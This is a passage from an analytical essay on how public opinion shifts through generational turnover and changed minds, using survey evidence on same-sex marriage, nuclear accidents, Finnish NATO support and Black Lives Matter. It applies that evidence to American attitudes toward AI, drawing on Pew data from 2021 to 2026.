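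Such small numbers may not mean that turnover is the faster process. If 1% of adults permanently change their views over two years, all in the same direction, opinion shifts by half a point a year, which is more than turnover produced in the worked example of the linear method. Normally people move in both directions and most of the changes cancel out. So the number of people who permanently change their views matters less than whether something pushes people in one direction for years.

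### Where people did change

Kiley and Vaisey found several kinds of exception, some of them related to age. Of the 108 survey questions with any sign of lasting change, 22 had a clear age pattern, and younger people changed more on 14 of those. On whether most people can be trusted, whether doctors should let terminal patients die, and whether the respondent is liberal or conservative, all evidence of lasting change disappeared after age 30. This fits the common idea that people are impressionable until their late twenties and then settle. But older people changed more on the other eight questions, and the remaining 86 had no consistent age pattern.

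Lasting change was also more common when something outside the person reinforced it. Someone who starts going to church makes friends there, and someone who switches party may change their public registration. Switching from liberal to conservative is a private matter, and people who did so changed back more often.

High-profile issues are another exception. All six items on gay rights showed evidence of lasting change, while party leaders were changing their own positions on same-sex marriage. Kiley and Vaisey point out that public attention is limited, so only a few issues can be this prominent at once.

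Finally, what a question refers to may change while its wording stays the same. Confidence in the leadership of the federal executive branch had the highest φ of all, almost entirely because of the panel interviewed in 2008, 2010 and 2012, in which φ was 0.95. Barack Obama replaced George W. Bush between that panel's first and second interviews, so people were mostly judging a different president rather than revising their opinion of the same one. In the panel that fell wholly within Obama's presidency, φ was 0.57.

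The test's most important limitation is that, although it is good at detecting changes that differ from person to person, it is poor at detecting changes that affect everyone alike, as a large period effect would. If an event permanently moved every respondent one step down a seven-point scale, the constant α would absorb the whole shift and φ would not change, as Kiley and Vaisey acknowledge.

Marijuana may be an example. Kiley and Vaisey found only weak signs of lasting change in people's views on legalisation and attributed the recent trend mainly to turnover. That is hard to reconcile with Hout's figures, which show support rising far more than turnover alone could explain. The constant in Kiley and Vaisey's model can't fully account for the discrepancy, because a one-way shift on a yes-or-no question means that some people change their answer and keep the new one, which ought to raise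 φ. Still, where the two analyses disagree about how far the public moved, Hout's repeated-survey figures are the better guide.

### Older people change too

*Population Aging, Intracohort Aging, and Sociopolitical Attitudes* (Danigelis, Hardy and Cutler, 2007) used 25 GSS surveys to test whether attitudes settle for good at 30 and whether people grow more conservative with age. It found that attitudes changed within cohorts aged 60 and over, often more than within cohorts aged 18 to 39. According to Live Science's *Busting Myth, People Turn More Liberal With Age*, the surveys covered 46,510 Americans between 1972 and 2004, and more of the change was in a liberal than in a conservative direction.

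Premarital sex and divorce were exceptions to the liberal trend. The Wilson Quarterly (2008) notes that both older and younger Americans became more conservative about them. Older people started from much more conservative positions, so they could become much more liberal and still be more conservative than the young.

Some of the apparent attitude change among older people may come from deaths rather than changed minds, because people with more schooling tend to be both more tolerant and longer-lived. Cohorts shrink quickly after age 60, so this would inflate the estimates much more for the old than for the young.

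Even so, the finding is compatible with Kiley and Vaisey's. Danigelis and colleagues measured how far a group's average view drifted over as much as 32 years, while Kiley and Vaisey looked for individuals who changed within four. A drift of a third of a point a year would be almost invisible in a four-year panel but would add up to more than ten points over 32 years. The two studies also agree about age more than their reputations suggest, since most of the items on which Kiley and Vaisey found lasting change showed no consistent difference between young and old. Kiley and Vaisey's result is better evidence that few people change in any given two years than that old people can't change.

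### Would a new issue behave the same way?

All of this evidence concerns long-standing issues. Hout required at least twenty years of answers, and the GSS mostly asks about subjects such as abortion, race, religion and crime, which adults had heard argued about since childhood. Kiley and Vaisey think most people had settled their views on gender, race and family by 18, before the GSS could interview them. Nobody now over 40 grew up with chatbots, so the usual reason for expecting adults to keep their views is much weaker for AI.

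The exceptions also suggest that opinion on AI may move within cohorts. The meaning of "artificial intelligence" changes between interviews, much as the meaning of "the executive branch" changed in January 2009. A person who answered a question about AI in early 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and answers it again in 2026 is judging very different products. AI also seems less awkward to discuss than abortion or suicide, and opinion about it probably overlaps with confidence in companies and governments. Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey's evidence suggests that opinions of that kind tend to move within cohorts.

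The eight items on which older people changed more include whether ageing parents should live with their children, a question many people don't face until middle age. Perhaps people are impressionable when an issue first concerns them, whatever their age. If so, a 60-year-old whose employer has just introduced AI is about as open to persuasion as a student. Eight items are weak evidence for this, but the idea is more relevant to AI than the general finding that views harden at 30.

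Computer use is a rough precedent, though it is a behaviour and not an opinion. Between 2000 and 2018, it rose within cohorts by about half a standard deviation, as adults who had grown up without computers began using them. Most of the gaps between cohorts were larger. Turnover accounted for much of the increase, even though people had strong practical reasons to start using computers.

One reason to doubt that opinion on AI will be as fluid as this suggests is that people without a view may still answer the question. Kiley and Vaisey found that people's answers about racial stereotypes were so inconsistent that earlier interviews hardly predicted later ones, although the GSS had included the questions since 1996. Answers about AI may be as inconsistent for a while. Random answers largely cancel out in a national percentage, so they would not produce a large swing by themselves, but they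 would make it hard to tell whether a swing was lasting.

The other reason is that people may judge a new issue by attitudes they have long held. Someone who distrusts strangers, large companies or the government can quickly form a view of AI without learning anything about it, and that view may be as stable as the distrust behind it. Davis found that distrust of other people was one of the attitudes most clearly tied to birth year, with later cohorts more distrustful. If opinion on AI rests largely on trust, turnover could already be making the public more suspicious of it.

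My own guess would put more weight on the newness of the issue, at least for the next few years.

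## Why did opinion on same-sex marriage change so quickly?

Same-sex marriage was a fairly new issue when American opinion on it began to move, so it shows how far adults can shift on a question they did not grow up debating. When GSS interviewers first asked about it in 1988, 71% of Americans were opposed. By 2006 opposition had fallen to 52%, a drop of about one point a year. The pace then picked up. Pew Research Center's *Growing Support for Gay Marriage* (2013) found that support rose from 33% in 2003 to 49% in 2013, or 1.6 points a year.

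Rosenfeld (2017), in *Moving a Mountain*, calculated the yearly change on 483 GSS attitude questions to find out how unusual this change was. Half of them moved by less than 0.24 points a year, and 95% by less than 0.97. Support for same-sex marriage rose by 1.76 points a year, from 11.6% in 1988 to 59.2% in 2016, the largest total change on any question. Support for legal marijuana rose about as fast over the same years. A few attitudes to race moved faster around the 1960s, but over shorter periods.

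Support for same-sex marriage stopped rising in about 2022. Gallup (2026) found that it grew from 27% in 1996 to 71% in 2022, a gain of 1.7 points a year, and was slightly lower from 2024 onwards. *Republican support for marriage equality, LGBTQ+ rights sinks* (Lotz, 2026) puts it at 65% in 2026. That is a fall of 1.5 points a year since 2022, almost as fast as the earlier rise.

### Changed minds overtook turnover

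The sociologist Dawn Michelle Baunach attributed about a third of the GSS trend on same-sex marriage to generational turnover. Pew's figures allow a rough check. Millennials, born after 1980, grew from 9% of adults in 2003 to 27% in 2013, mostly at the expense of much older people. In 2003, 51% of Millennials favoured same-sex marriage, against 17% of the generation born between 1928 and 1945. Replacing 18% of adults from the older generation with Millennials would have raised support by about six points (0.18 × 34). Pew found a rise of 16 points, so the other ten must have come mainly from people changing their minds.

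People's own accounts fit this. In 2013, 14% of adults told Pew that they had switched to supporting same-sex marriage, while only 3% opposed it but did not say they always had. The match is only approximate, because some of the 14% may have switched before 2003 and people's memories of their past opinions are unreliable.

Kranjac and Wagmiller split a longer span into three periods. They used the GSS question on sexual relations between two adults of the same sex, asked since 1973, and tracked the share who answered "not wrong at all". The table gives their results in percentage points, with yearly rates calculated from them. As before, the two parts do not add up exactly to the total.

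| Period | Total change | Within-cohort change | Turnover | Within-cohort change per year | Turnover per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1973–1991 | +3.5 | −4.6 | +4.8 | −0.26 | +0.27 |
| 1991–2002 | +16.9 | +9.6 | +4.9 | +0.87 | +0.45 |
| 2002–2018 | +26.6 | +21.0 | +8.2 | +1.31 | +0.51 |
| 1973–2018 | +47.0 | +27.2 | +17.4 | +0.60 | +0.39 |

Opinion change within cohorts overtook generational turnover after 1991. It was about twice as large from then until 2002, and more than two and a half times as large afterward. Turnover also sped up, but it never added much more than half a point a year, even though young and old people's views differed widely.

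The swing within cohorts may understate the effect of events. If acceptance fell before 1991 because people were ageing, and ageing kept lowering it afterwards, later events and conditions must have raised it by more than the table shows.

Kranjac and Wagmiller also adjusted for changes in the American population's race, family structure, region, schooling, politics and churchgoing. This cut their turnover estimate by 46% for the whole span and by 60% to 70% within the separate periods, but it changed the within-cohort estimates by only 6% to 8%. Much of the gap between generations therefore came from younger people being better educated and less religious, among other differences, but these population changes explained little of the change in opinion within generations.

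Other decompositions also find that changed minds mattered more than generational replacement. Downey, in *The Remarkable Decline of Homophobia*, estimates that of a 46-point rise in acceptance since 1987, cohort differences alone would have produced about 12 points and period effects alone about 29. Downey, Baunach, and Kranjac and Wagmiller all relied on the GSS, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. The policy group Third Way provides more independent support in *The Big Shift*, which used 98 national surveys from 2004 to 2011 and also concluded that changed minds mattered more.

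### Who changed, and why

A panel survey interviews the same people each time, so generational turnover can't explain changes in its results. In *Changing Attitudes Toward Same-Sex Marriage*, Lee and Mutz (2018) followed 1,378 American adults who were asked in November 2008, October 2014 and February 2016 whether same-sex couples should have no legal recognition, civil unions only, or full marriage rights. Support for full marriage rights rose by 13 points, about 1.8 points a year. Between one interview and the next, 16% to 29% of respondents changed their answer, mostly towards support.

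Lee and Mutz tested three explanations: more people had come to know someone gay, people had become less religious, and people had gained more education. They compared each person only with the same person at an earlier date, so fixed traits such as upbringing could not distort the result. All three explanations held up:

- People who gained a gay friend or relative became more than 20 points likelier to support full marriage rights.
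- The predicted chance of support rose from 18.9% for someone who attended religious services more than once a week to 53.3% if the same person stopped going. Ceasing to identify as a born-again Christian more than doubled it.
- It rose from 21.8% to 46.3% if a person went from not finishing high school to having a bachelor's degree.

These effects are large, but few people's lives changed that much in eight years. The share with a gay friend or relative rose from 64.0% to 71.3%, and a 20-point effect on an extra 7% of people adds only about 1.5 points to the national figure. Together, the three explanations account for about 4 of the 13 points. The other nine or so came from something Lee and Mutz did not measure.

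Whatever caused the change affected nearly everyone. Age, sex, race, income, schooling and region made no difference to how much people's opinions moved. Republicans moved more than Democrats, and moderates more than liberals, but Democrats and liberals had less room to move because so many already supported same-sex marriage. Lee and Mutz also tested whether particular leaders and laws had influenced opinion. Democrats and African Americans might have followed President Obama, who endorsed same-sex marriage in 2012, Catholics might have followed Pope Francis, and residents of states that had just legalised same-sex marriage might have adjusted to the new norm. None of these groups moved noticeably more than other people. This is good evidence against effects confined to one group, but such comparisons could not detect an event that moved the whole country equally.

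Rosenfeld thinks that contact did more than an eight-year panel can show, because most of the increase in contact came before the panel began. In *Newsweek* polls, the share of Americans who said they had a gay or lesbian friend or acquaintance rose from 22.6% in 1985 to 67.0% in 2008. That share passed 50% in about 1995, and support for same-sex marriage passed 50% in about 2012. If contact takes about 17 years to change opinion, the rapid shift of the 2010s was partly a delayed result of people coming out in the 1990s. The timing fits this explanation but is weak evidence for it, because many other things about American life also changed in those decades.

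The polls are a little more persuasive. Rosenfeld's model suggests that a person with a 35% chance of supporting same-sex marriage would have a 53% chance after gaining a gay friend or acquaintance. Gay people may have come out mainly to friends they expected to be sympathetic, which would inflate that figure. The link remained after Rosenfeld adjusted for age, party, region and schooling, but only a panel such as Lee and Mutz's can compare the same people before and after.

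People usually form a view of a friend, colleague or cousin before learning that he or she is gay, so prejudice is less likely to spoil the first meeting than it is with race, which is usually visible from the start. Rosenfeld cites research that found contact with sexual minorities reduces prejudice more than contact with other minorities does.

Contact alone does not explain why the trend turned so sharply. The share of Americans who told the GSS that gay sex was always wrong fell from 77.4% in 1991 to 66.1% in 1993, and the older and younger generations all began shifting the same way at about the same time. Rosenfeld links the turn to Bill Clinton's 1992 presidential campaign. Clinton promised to let gay people serve in the military and, in a televised convention speech, named them among the groups that politicians had wrongly cast as outsiders. Until then, leading politicians had been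 hostile or silent, and most Americans did not know anyone openly gay who might have given them a different impression. Rosenfeld acknowledges that the timing does not prove the campaign caused the change. Clinton also later signed a law that denied federal recognition to same-sex marriages, which makes a lasting effect from the campaign less plausible.

### Evidence that attitudes are stable

Ekstam reads the panel evidence very differently in *Change and Continuity in Attitudes Toward Homosexuality Across the Lifespan*, which uses the same 2006 to 2014 GSS panels in which Kiley and Vaisey found signs of lasting change on gay rights. Ekstam calculated the correlation between people's answers in the first interview and in the last, four years later. A correlation of 1 means that people kept exactly the same positions relative to one another, and 0 means that the first answer did not help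 predict the last.

The correlation between people's old and new answers was 0.70 for same-sex marriage and 0.72 for same-sex relations. Only party identification, at 0.80, was more stable. Whether people called themselves liberal or conservative was less stable, at 0.59, as were answers on abortion, marijuana, race and immigration. Stability increased with age. Ekstam estimates that old and new answers matched about 29% more closely at age 80 than at 18 on marriage, and about 35% more closely on same-sex relations. Ekstam concludes that people form these attitudes mostly early in life, which would mean that generational turnover caused a large part of the national change.

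The stability and the rapid national shift are compatible, because a correlation is unaffected by changes that everyone shares equally. Suppose five people rate same-sex marriage 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 out of 100, and four years later each rates it seven points higher. The correlation between the two sets of ratings is a perfect 1, even though all five people have become more supportive. Something close to this happened in Ekstam's sample, where average support rose from 0.46 to 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1 in four years, while people mostly kept their places in the order. Ekstam points out that the average and the correlation are statistically independent.

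The conclusion about turnover is harder to accept. The panels gained no new cohorts, so the rise in average support came from people already surveyed. If older people were much less open to change, their views should have changed less, but Lee and Mutz found no such pattern. In Pew's surveys, the increase in support did not shrink steadily with age either. Between 2003 and 2013 support rose by 19 points among Millennials, 8 among people born from 1965 to 1980, 5 among Baby Boomers and 14 among the generation before them. The Millennial figure partly reflects younger members reaching adulthood, but support still rose more in the oldest generation than in the two after it.

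Ekstam's finding about age is also less certain than the finding of overall stability. It was statistically significant in only two of the three panels, and Ekstam acknowledges that it may reflect differences between birth cohorts rather than ageing.

The panels differ more on how many people switched in each direction. Pacific Standard's *Gay Marriage* describes a study, begun in 2006, in which 28% of people who had rejected a restrictive statement about marriage later agreed with it. Enough people moved the other way to leave the overall percentages unchanged. The Lee and Mutz panel also contained many switchers, but most of them moved in the same direction. Differences in wording and dates may partly explain this.

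### What made it fast

Several conditions meant that people who changed their minds mostly moved toward support. The best evidence is for personal contact with gay people. This contact grew out of the AIDS epidemic of the 1980s, when many gay men had no right to visit their partners in hospital or inherit from them. The epidemic pushed gay men to organise politically, which meant coming out. Attitudes did not soften at first, and the share of Americans who called gay sex always wrong rose from 74% in 1980 to 77% in 1988.

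Campaigners also changed their arguments more than once. Kranjac and Wagmiller describe a debate that moved from religion and morality towards civil rights. Yet Kathleen Hull, a sociologist writing in The Society Pages (2014), reports that campaigners found, in research after state ballot votes, that arguments about rights were mostly ineffective. Messages about love and family worked better, and campaigners adopted them. Both accounts could be right about different years, but they make it hard to credit any single framing with the change in opinion. Rosenfeld adds that talk of love and commitment was convincing partly because people could check it against couples they knew.

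Legal change also let people see whether same-sex marriage had the effects its opponents predicted. Massachusetts began marrying same-sex couples in 2004, and 17 states allowed it by early 2014. Hull argues that predictions of harm to families lost credibility when the harm did not occur. The Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage nationwide in 2015, and acceptance of same-sex relations rose from 49.3% in 2014 to 58.3% in 2018. But the law also followed opinion. GSS figures reported by the Press Herald, a newspaper in Maine, show that support for same-sex marriage had risen from 11% in 1988 to 56% before the Court ruled.

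The campaign took decades and lost most of its early contests. By 2008, voters had rejected same-sex marriage in nearly three dozen state referendums, but in 2012 its supporters won votes in four states. Money does not explain the campaign's eventual success. In the early 1990s, the main groups opposed to gay rights had more than ten times the income of the main groups in favour, and in 2010 they still had about three times as much.

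Even with all of this in its favour, opinion on same-sex marriage moved only one or two points a year in most surveys. The fastest series that Lee and Mutz cite, from NBC News and the *Wall Street Journal*, rose 29 points in 11 years, or 2.6 a year. Pew's longest series rose 19 points in 14 years, or 1.4 a year. At one to two points a year, opinion moves two to four points in two years and 10 to 20 in ten.

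Opinion can change much faster over short periods. The share calling gay sex always wrong fell by more than five points a year between 1991 and 1993, and the *Press Herald* reported that support for same-sex marriage in the GSS rose eight points between 2012 and 2014. Parts of the public can move faster still, in either direction. Republican support rose 14 points in the same two years. Lotz reports that, by Gallup's measure, it then fell from 55% in 2022 to 37% in 2026, or 4.5 points a year, though this may be partly because supporters of same-sex marriage left the party.

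## How far can a sudden event move opinion, and does the change last?

Support for same-sex marriage took ten years to rise by 16 points in Pew's surveys. Finnish support for joining NATO rose by 34 points in about five months. *Russia's invasion of Ukraine shifted the opinion of a majority of Finns* (2022), from the Finnish business think tank EVA, reports that 60% of Finns favoured membership in March 2022, which implies about 26% the previous autumn. EVA has asked about membership every year since 1998.

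Turnover can explain almost none of a change this fast. About 1.3% of Finnish adults die each year, and about as many Finns turn 18, so newcomers replaced five or six of every 1,000 adults in those five months. If everyone who died had opposed membership and every newcomer had favoured it, support would have risen by about half a point. If the newcomers were 30 points more favourable than the dead, still a wide gap between generations, it would have risen by less than 0.2 points. Apart from a few points of possible sampling error, the rest must have come from people changing their minds.

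### Nuclear accidents

Nuclear power is the closest technological precedent for AI. Many people fear nuclear power, serious accidents are rare, and countries have reacted differently to the same accident.

On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, without killing anyone. Resources for the Future's *Public opinion and nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island* compares more than forty polls from the months that followed. In Harris polls, Americans who wanted more nuclear plants had outnumbered opponents by 26 points before the accident. Their lead fell to one point shortly afterward, recovered to 19 points by August, then vanished in the autumn, around the time a presidential commission published its report on the accident. By January 1980 it was 12 points. The lead shrinks by two points for every one percent of people who change sides, so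 support fell by about 12 points at first and was still about seven points down after nine months.

Views on safety barely moved. The share of Americans who called nuclear plants "not so safe" rose by two points, to 30%. Resources for the Future suggests that people interpreted the accident in line with what they already thought. Supporters noticed that nobody was hurt, while opponents believed that only luck had prevented a catastrophe.

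Polls from before and after an accident can mislead if the earlier one is too old. Gallup found that 45% of Americans opposed a nuclear plant in their area in June 1976 and 60% in April 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident. Most of that 15-point rise probably came before the accident. Harris had already found 56% opposed in October 1978, and CBS News and the *New York Times* got virtually the same result just after the accident.

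The Chernobyl explosion in April 1986 was far worse than the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. That June, 73% of Americans told Gallup they opposed a local nuclear plant, but it is unclear how much Chernobyl contributed to the rise in opposition since 1979. In the American Physical Society's *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power*, the sociologist Eugene Rosa argued that the accident turned an ambivalent public into a firmly opposed one. Yet IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic concerns fuel nuclear support* reports that Rosa's analysis of 26 years of polls found that opposition grew strongly in the early 1980s, during the build-up of nuclear weapons in Europe, and that Chernobyl had little effect. Bisconti Research, a polling firm that works for the nuclear industry, also found only a slight dip in support in 1986, which had reversed by autumn. It seems more likely that Chernobyl had little effect,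 since that account rests on a single question that pollsters asked repeatedly.

Swedes were more alarmed. The SOM Institute at the University of Gothenburg began asking about nuclear power a few months after Chernobyl, when 75% wanted to phase it out and 12% wanted to keep using it in the long run. By 2025, 30% wanted a phase-out and 49% wanted continued use (Holmberg, Karlsson and Rönnerstrand, 2026, *Gör Sverige kärnkraftsstort igen*). Because the series began after the accident, it can't show how much opposition rose at first, but opposition has fallen slowly since. The table gives the share who wanted to keep using nuclear power, starting the year before the Fukushima meltdowns in Japan. The Moderates are the main centre-right party.

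| Group | 2010 | 2011 | 2017 | 2020 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Swedes | 44% | 35% | 26% | 31% | 54% | 49% |
| Aged 16–29 | 30% | 21% | 23% | 27% | 45% | 41% |
| Aged 65 and over | 49% | 40% | 24% | 29% | 56% | 50% |
| Moderate supporters | 63% | 51% | 35% | 45% | 80% | 73% |
| Social Democrat supporters | 33% | 29% | 17% | 20% | 41% | 38% |

In Sweden, support for nuclear power fell by nine points in the year of the Fukushima accident and by another nine over the next six years. The accident probably did not cause all of the second fall. Opposition peaked in 2016 and 2017, around the time that parties on both sides signed a broad energy agreement, and fell after the Christian Democrats and then the Moderates left the agreement.

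The 23-point rise between 2020 and 2022 was larger than any change after an accident in the table. Holmberg and colleagues credit the right-wing parties, which campaigned for more nuclear power before winning the 2022 election. That can't be the whole explanation, because support also doubled among Social Democrats, whose party was on the other side. Energy prices rose sharply across Europe in the same years, and opinion also moved toward nuclear power in Japan, where Swedish parties have no influence.

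Generational turnover did not drive the long recovery either. Young Swedes were less keen on nuclear power than older ones in the 1980s, and the same is true of young Swedes today. That looks like an age effect, in which case turnover would not have raised support.

### Fukushima in Japan and the United States

The earthquake and tsunami of March 11, 2011 caused meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes. Japanese opinion on nuclear power took months to change. *Nuclear Power and Shifts in Japanese Public Opinion* (Penney, 2012) cites polls by the newspaper *Asahi Shimbun* in which 28% wanted less nuclear power or none in 2007, and 41% did in April 2011. By November, the share was 70% in a poll by the broadcaster NHK. *Public Opinion on Nuclear Power Generation Measured in Continuous Polls* (Kitada, 2013) used surveys by several organisations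 and found that the share who wanted to abolish or reduce nuclear power had been 20% to 30% for three decades, and reached 70% four to six months after the accident.

What people learned after the accident therefore seems to have mattered more than the first pictures of it. Penney points to increasingly critical reporting on the industry's safety failures, and Kitada to a wave of news about renewable energy. The change was also narrower than it appears from the 70%, because 60% of the public still regarded nuclear power as inevitable.

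The fall in Japanese support for nuclear power after the Fukushima accident lasted about a decade. World Nuclear News' *Poll finds record support for Japanese reactor restarts* reports that about 30% favoured restarting Japan's idle reactors in each of *Asahi*'s annual polls from 2013. Support rose to 38% in 2022 and 51% in February 2023, as energy became more expensive after Russia invaded Ukraine. The Star's *Embracing a nuclear-powered future* (2026) reports that it was 51% again in February 2026, and 66% among people aged 18 to 29, who were small children or young teenagers at the time of the accident. Other pollsters find less support. In Jiji Press' *Over 40 Pct Back Restart of Nuclear Plants* (2025), 44.7% favoured restarts and 26.1% opposed them, while the rest had no opinion or did not know.

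Fukushima had no measurable effect on American support for nuclear energy after a year. Gallup's *Americans Still Favor Nuclear Power a Year After Fukushima* (2012) reports 57% support both just before the accident and twelve months later. But in the week after the accident, 39% told Pew they favoured more use of nuclear power, down from 45% or 47% the previous October (Pew Research Center's full table of results gives the lower figure, and its *Opposition to Nuclear Power Rises Amid Japanese Crisis* the higher). Pew had found the same 39% in September 2005, when there had been no accident.

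American support for nuclear power then fell for other reasons, from 57% in 2012 to 44% in 2016 in Gallup's surveys. Gallup thinks the cause was probably cheap oil and gas, which made nuclear power seem less necessary. Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* reports that support had risen to 61% by March 2025. However, its *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026) reports that 53% of Americans would oppose a plant in their own area.

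GlobeScan's *Opposition to nuclear energy grows* (2011) shows that countries reacted differently to the Fukushima accident. Between 2005 and the months after the accident, opposition to new plants rose from 73% to 90% in Germany, from 66% to 83% in France and from 61% to 80% in Russia. Over the same period, support for new plants rose slightly in Britain and stayed flat in the United States. Some of the rise in opposition may have come before the accident, but distance from Japan does not explain which countries reacted.

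### Finland and NATO

Finnish opinion on NATO had been more or less constant since the early 1990s, according to Juho Rahkonen of the polling company Taloustutkimus in Atlantic Council's *Survey*. Even Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 produced no lasting jump in support. In 2017, only 19% wanted to join, The Nomad Today reports.

The full-scale invasion of Ukraine on February 24, 2022 had a very different effect on Finnish support for joining NATO. Stars and Stripes (2022) reports that fewer than a third of Finns favoured joining in January, and 53% did in a poll on February 23 to 25, which began the day before the invasion. EVA found 60% in favour in March. That autumn, EVA (2023) found 78% favourable to membership and 8% unfavourable. The autumn question was slightly different because Finland had already applied, so EVA asked how people felt about membership rather than whether to seek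 it.

The change may have held for three reasons. The threat stayed visible, since Finland shares a long border with Russia and the war continued. Party leaders agreed on joining NATO, and parliament backed the application by 188 votes to 8. The process was also quick. Finland applied in May 2022 and joined in April 2023, so opponents had little time to regroup.

The order of events shows that the leaders did not start the change. By March, before the government had proposed joining, 48% of Finns said they would support membership even if the leaders did not recommend it. The leaders may have added to the majority and helped to keep it, but the three reasons applied at the same time, and one case can't show how much each contributed.

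### Black Lives Matter

Black Lives Matter, an American movement against racism and police violence, began in 2013. On May 25, 2020, a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, and protests spread across the country. Pew Research Center (2025) puts support for the movement at 67% that June. The Washington Times (2023) reports that Pew had found 55% support in August 2017 and found 55% again in September 2020, so the 12-point gain was gone within three months. In the same series, support was 56% in March 2022 and 51% in 2023. Axios' *Killing of Houston native George Floyd didn't spur major changes* (2025) reports that it was 52% by 2025.

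White adults accounted for most of the decline in support for Black Lives Matter after June 2020. Pew found that between June and September, support fell from 60% to 45% among White adults and from 77% to 66% among Hispanic adults. White people are a little over three-fifths of American adults, so their 15-point fall makes up about nine points of the 12-point overall drop. Support stayed at nearly 90% among Black adults, who were the most likely to have experienced racial discrimination themselves.

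Disappointment may have kept support down afterwards. In September 2020, 52% of Americans expected the new attention to racial inequality to improve Black people's lives. Five years later, 72% told Pew that it had not. Disappointment can't explain the fall in the summer of 2020, though, when most people still expected change.

### What separates lasting jumps from temporary ones

Jumps in opinion have tended to last when their cause was still present months later. The war behind Finland's jump continued, and the accident behind Japan's left towns empty and reactors idle for years. By contrast, American support for offshore drilling mostly recovered after the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill was stopped. Pew Research Center (2011) found that 63% of Americans favoured more offshore drilling in February 2010, before the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded that April. Support was 44% in June, while oil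 was still pouring out. Engineers capped the well in July, and support rose to 51% by October and 57% by the following March.

Agreement between parties probably also helps a change last. In Finland the parties agreed and the jump in opinion lasted, while American parties divided over Black Lives Matter and the jump in support did not last. Sweden partly fits this pattern, since support for nuclear power began to recover when two parties left the energy agreement. But American opinion on nuclear power rose and fell with little change in what party leaders said, so party agreement can't be necessary for large changes in opinion.

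A formal decision is weaker evidence that a change in opinion will last than the Finnish case suggests. Sweden began closing the Barsebäck nuclear plant in the late 1990s, and support for a phase-out fell from 57% in 1998 to 34% in 2003. Voters had not asked for the closure, and not even most supporters of the governing Social Democrats wanted it. Japan's government decided in 2012 to phase out nuclear power and reversed that decision two years later, but most people continued to oppose restarting reactors. Whether a decision settles an argument or revives it may depend on whether a large majority already agrees with it.

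Even a long-lasting change in opinion can reverse. Japanese opposition to restarting nuclear reactors lasted ten years, then gave way within about two years when energy prices rose. A change like that counts as lasting for a forecast two or five years ahead, but it might not for one that runs to 2036.

### How often events move opinion

Well-known jumps in opinion are a biased sample. Researchers and journalists write about Finland in 2022 because opinion moved, and seldom about Finland in 2014, when it did not. The jumps also tend to look larger than they were, because the poll that people remember is usually the highest or lowest of several, and part of its difference from the others is sampling error.

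A fairer test is to look at every event of one kind, whether or not opinion moved. After one of the three best-known nuclear accidents, American support for nuclear power was down about seven points nine months later. Another caused little or no drop within a few months, and the third caused none after a year. All three received enormous news coverage. Answers to most of Rosenfeld's survey questions also changed slowly over decades that included wars, recessions and terrorist attacks, although averages over decades would hide a jump that reversed.

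An AI accident that ended quickly and hurt few people would be more like Three Mile Island than the invasion of Ukraine. Judging by these cases, it might move opinion by 5 to 15 points for some months, with much less of that shift left after a year or two. A lasting 30-point shift would need a harm that people could see continuing, and perhaps leaders who agreed on how to respond.

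## How has opinion on AI moved since 2021?

Pew Research Center has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. The results in the table come from *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026), and the survey dates come from Pew's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026).

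| Survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Fourteen points of the 15-point rise in concern came between December 2022 and the summer of 2023. Most of the newly concerned seem to have moved from the middle answer, which fell ten points, while the excited share fell five.

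OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, about two weeks before the December survey began. Concern was then only one point higher than 13 months before, so the launch itself alarmed few people. Opinion moved over the next seven and a half months, as millions of people tried the chatbot, OpenAI released its more capable model GPT-4, and researchers and company leaders signed public letters about the dangers of AI. Pew's figures can't show how much each contributed.

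The change was a period effect, with concern rising in every age group. It rose by 13 points among adults under 30, by 14 among those aged 30 to 49, and by 16 in both older groups. Deaths and new adults could have moved the total by only a fraction of a point in that time. The rise was nearly as large as the rise Pew found in support for same-sex marriage over ten years, and the national figure has stayed within two points of its new level for three years. That fits the pattern of other lasting jumps, since AI did not go away after 2023.

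Pew changed its wording after the 2021 survey, in which the question began with a short definition of AI and referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs". The old wording could have hidden a small change in opinion between 2021 and 2022, but it can't explain the jump from 2022 to 2023, because Pew used the same wording and interviewed everyone online in both years. Pew added some telephone interviews before the 2024 survey, when concern moved by only one point. It is therefore safest to measure the rise from 38% in 2022 rather than 37% in 2021, though this makes little difference.

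### Younger and older adults moved in opposite directions

The flat total since 2023 gives the impression that Americans made up their minds that year and stopped. The share of each age group who were more concerned than excited tells a different story:

| Age | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Change since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31% | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% | +13 |
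| 30–49 | 34% | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% | +3 |
| 50–64 | 41% | 43% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% | −12 |
| 65 and over | 43% | 45% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% | −2 |

Adults under 30 are about a fifth of American adults, and those aged 50 to 64 are a little under a quarter. The rise among the younger group therefore added about 2.6 points to the national figure, and the fall among the older group subtracted about 2.8. The changes in the other two age groups also nearly cancelled each other out.

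The margin of error is 1.8 points for the whole 2026 sample, but at least four points for an age group that makes up a fifth of it. The changes of two and three points could therefore easily be due to chance. The changes of 12 and 13 points are too large for that, and the fall among people aged 50 to 64 continued through three surveys in a row.

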